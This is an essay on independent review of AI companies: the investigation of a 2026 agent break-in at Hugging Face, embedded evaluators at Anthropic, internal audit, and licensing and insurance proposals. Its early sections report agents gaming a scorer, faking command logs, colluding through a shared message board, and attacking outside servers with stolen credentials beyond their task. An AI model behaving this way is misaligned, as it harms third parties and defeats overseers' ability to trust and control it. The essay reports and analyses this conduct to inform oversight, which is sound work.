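The three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 had no power over OpenAI either, but they saw far more of its evidence than Axon's advisers are known to have seen of Axon's. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in detail. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. It gave them about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion.

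A sample chosen that way could easily mislead, because it leaves out agents that took part in ways nobody thought to search for. The reviewers asked how OpenAI had built the dataset and noted its gaps in their drafts. OpenAI invited them back twice in August and gave them a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. The reviewers also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down.

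OpenAI set the period the reviewers could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. Six resembled questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The reviewers could not assess several important subjects: OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

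The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not use this method, because they believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

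OpenAI had apparently never set up that check. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to fool it, and some thought records on Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, although they recognised it was outside their task. Some agents also learned to fake the record of the commands they had run. The reviewers found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the fakes were small, obvious tests.

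These findings are probably right in outline, but the reviewers had doubts about the details. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. About 5% of the attacking agents were also copies of Sol. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the copy of Sol reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

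### What came of the investigation

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the reviewers' private report had more than 100. According to the reviewers, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they pointed it out.

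METR does not accept payment for its assessments, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given it access and tokens. It used about $400,000 of free computing for this investigation. The need for access probably puts more pressure on METR than money does, because it can do this work only if companies keep inviting it. Wijk and colleagues admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from bringing in investigators affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A central fund like Gujarat's, which freed auditors from depending on factories for fees, would not free METR from depending on AI companies for access.

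There is little sign that the investigation changed OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI had begun its two-week training pause by 4 August, before the reviewers had seen the fuller evidence. It announced the pause eight days before they published on 26 August, and restarted its largest training run two days after publication. Nobody had asked the reviewers whether restarting was safe, because the planned fixes were outside their scope. They may still have influenced OpenAI privately, and the company's own report on the incident drew partly on their work.

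The investigation had a more visible effect on Anthropic. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he gave the break-in as one of his two reasons and linked to METR's account of it. He mentioned the investigation's findings that agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Hugging Face could describe the attack on its own servers, but explaining why the agents had done it required the transcripts.

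The Decoder reports that METR wanted later investigations to go further and try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures dealt with the cause. This could take weeks or months, so a company that wants to restart training would have to choose between waiting for the results and going ahead without them.

### From visiting reviewers to embedded ones

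METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. On 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The model had been on sale for about three months by then, so the review came too late to affect its release.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had much deeper access, including to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It could also compare Anthropic's private documents with its public ones. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public Risk Report for August said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level that mattered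 for its capability threshold. The private version added that Anthropic might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

Without access to the private version, an outsider could not have known how uncertain Anthropic was. Informal polls pointed the other way, with Anthropic's staff estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a speedup for individuals is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

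Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers still had to take much of this on trust. But METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, which is better than a report that does not disclose them.

Embedded evaluators are meant to have this kind of access all the time. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

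Reviewers had usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Much of the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the argument. Most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had no plans to sell, so a review before release would not have covered that model. Apollo had an interest in making this case, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

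### Terms of access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

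The right to publish was harder to agree on. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on and settled on three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Publication |
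|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | One narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio's task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic could in principle stop SecureBio from publishing embarrassing findings. METR is in a much stronger position, because Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents or practices.

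Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard but less clearly meets the operational part, since a group that studies frontier models can't do much without access to them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its supervisors, who work for an authority that can punish it.

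Outside reviewers' own security also needs checking. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. The stolen key was a minor loss, but a team with six Anthropic laptops is a much more attractive target. AI companies therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what reviewers can see, though they can also use it as an excuse to hide things.

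By early December the embedded evaluators had been at Anthropic for less than two months. They did not produce the November report on the speed of Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said in a post on X, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the report came from a separate project that began well before theirs. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Neither company had publicly named a decision that an embedded evaluator had changed.

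### Internal audit

A company can also employ reviewers who report to its board. Banks and listed companies commonly do this through internal audit, a team that checks whether management controls risk as it claims to. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for AI developers in which a chief audit executive would propose a plan, the board would approve it, and the auditors would report their findings directly to the board.

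The main appeal of an internal auditor is the reporting line to the board. OpenAI's directors learned of the Bing test in India only because an employee happened to take one of them aside. An auditor responsible for checking releases would have had a duty to tell them, and could have asked to see the safety board's approval for each model. The directors, unlike the auditor, had the authority to act. Internal auditors usually report in private to people with power over the company, while embedded evaluators inform the public but have no formal power over the company.

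Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model audits check whether tests for dangerous abilities can be trusted. They give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce experts, can delay a release and go out of date quickly. System audits examine what surrounds a model, such as access controls and monitoring, which change more slowly. Governance audits check how the company makes decisions, including who can override a safety committee. They are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but a company with excellent procedures could get a good mark despite having a dangerous model, a weakness shared by Responsible Care's audits.

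Staffing an audit involves a trade-off between secrecy and independence. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but their careers depend on the company they audit. An outside firm is more independent but harder to trust with secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture in which an internal chief brings in outside specialists and limits each person's access to what the task requires.

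An annual audit would be too slow for many safety decisions. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. They suggest adding quicker reviews and continuous checks, though frequent audits take up the time of safety staff who have to answer auditors' questions.

Nobody has measured whether internal audit changes safety decisions at AI companies, and few companies seem to have tried it. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing checks covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. A European code of practice now requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board, but lets each company decide how. Founder-led boards are probably the hardest problem. An auditor whose budget depends on the chief executive would be in the same position as NASA's safety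 offices.

### Laws and proposals for choosing reviewers

In a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord has no legal force, and each company can pick its own reviewer and negotiate the terms, as Anthropic did with METR. It may make it embarrassing for a company to have no reviewer, as the Seoul commitments seem to have done for companies without a safety framework.

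Several legislators want something closer to a licensed profession. In the usual version, the government sets the safety goals and licenses private groups, called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers meet them. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and that competing private verifiers could keep their standards up to date. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes four examples:

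- The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would also report to federal overseers.
- California's SB 813 proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body that the state's attorney general had accredited.
- Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
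- Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

The essay objects that the developer would typically still choose and pay the verifier. A licence sets a minimum standard, and the threat of losing it may deter outright fraud. But Gujarat's regulator could also decertify dishonest auditors, and they still reported what the factories wanted. Protection from lawsuits makes the problem worse because it raises the value of a lenient certificate to the company buying it. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would help to check the reviewers but would not change who hires them.

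None of these bills, as AI Frontiers describes them, assigns verifiers at random or pays them from a central fund. Random assignment would be weaker with only five verifiers, as in Connecticut, than it was in Gujarat, but a central fund would work with any number.

The essay's preferred approach is mandatory liability insurance, which would require a developer to insure itself against the harm its models cause. An insurer would have to judge the risk before setting a price. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money.

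| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who checks the reviewer | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee but depends on companies for access | Readers, as far as redactions allow | Anthropic |
| Internal audit | The company | The company | The board | Management or the board |
| White House accord | Each company | Left to each company | Nobody with legal power | Each company |
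| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The body that grants licences | The developer, unless government steps in |
| Mandatory insurance | The developer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer bears the cost of its mistakes | An insurer could, if releases require cover |

Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would require the full payout. The insurer expects to lose $10 million a year and will charge more than that. If the insurer's engineers find a fault that raises the chance to 5%, the expected loss becomes $50 million. The developer then has a reason to fix the fault if the repair costs less than the extra premium, even if nobody can order the repair. If the law requires cover before release and every insurer refuses to provide it, the developer cannot release the model.

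The same policy gives the insurer much less reason to worry about the largest disasters. A catastrophe that did $100 billion of damage would cost it no more than one that did $1 billion, because the policy limit caps its liability. Insurers also base prices on past losses, and they have no records of AI disasters this large. Insurance would probably work best for harms like the break-in at Hugging Face, which cause financial losses often enough for insurers to price them.

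For larger dangers, someone would need the power to block a model's training or release. In November Amodei proposed laws on auditing and embedded evaluators, and limits on training and release that government agencies or licensed outsiders could enforce. Until such a law passes, METR's staff at Anthropic can publish a warning about a model but cannot delay its release.
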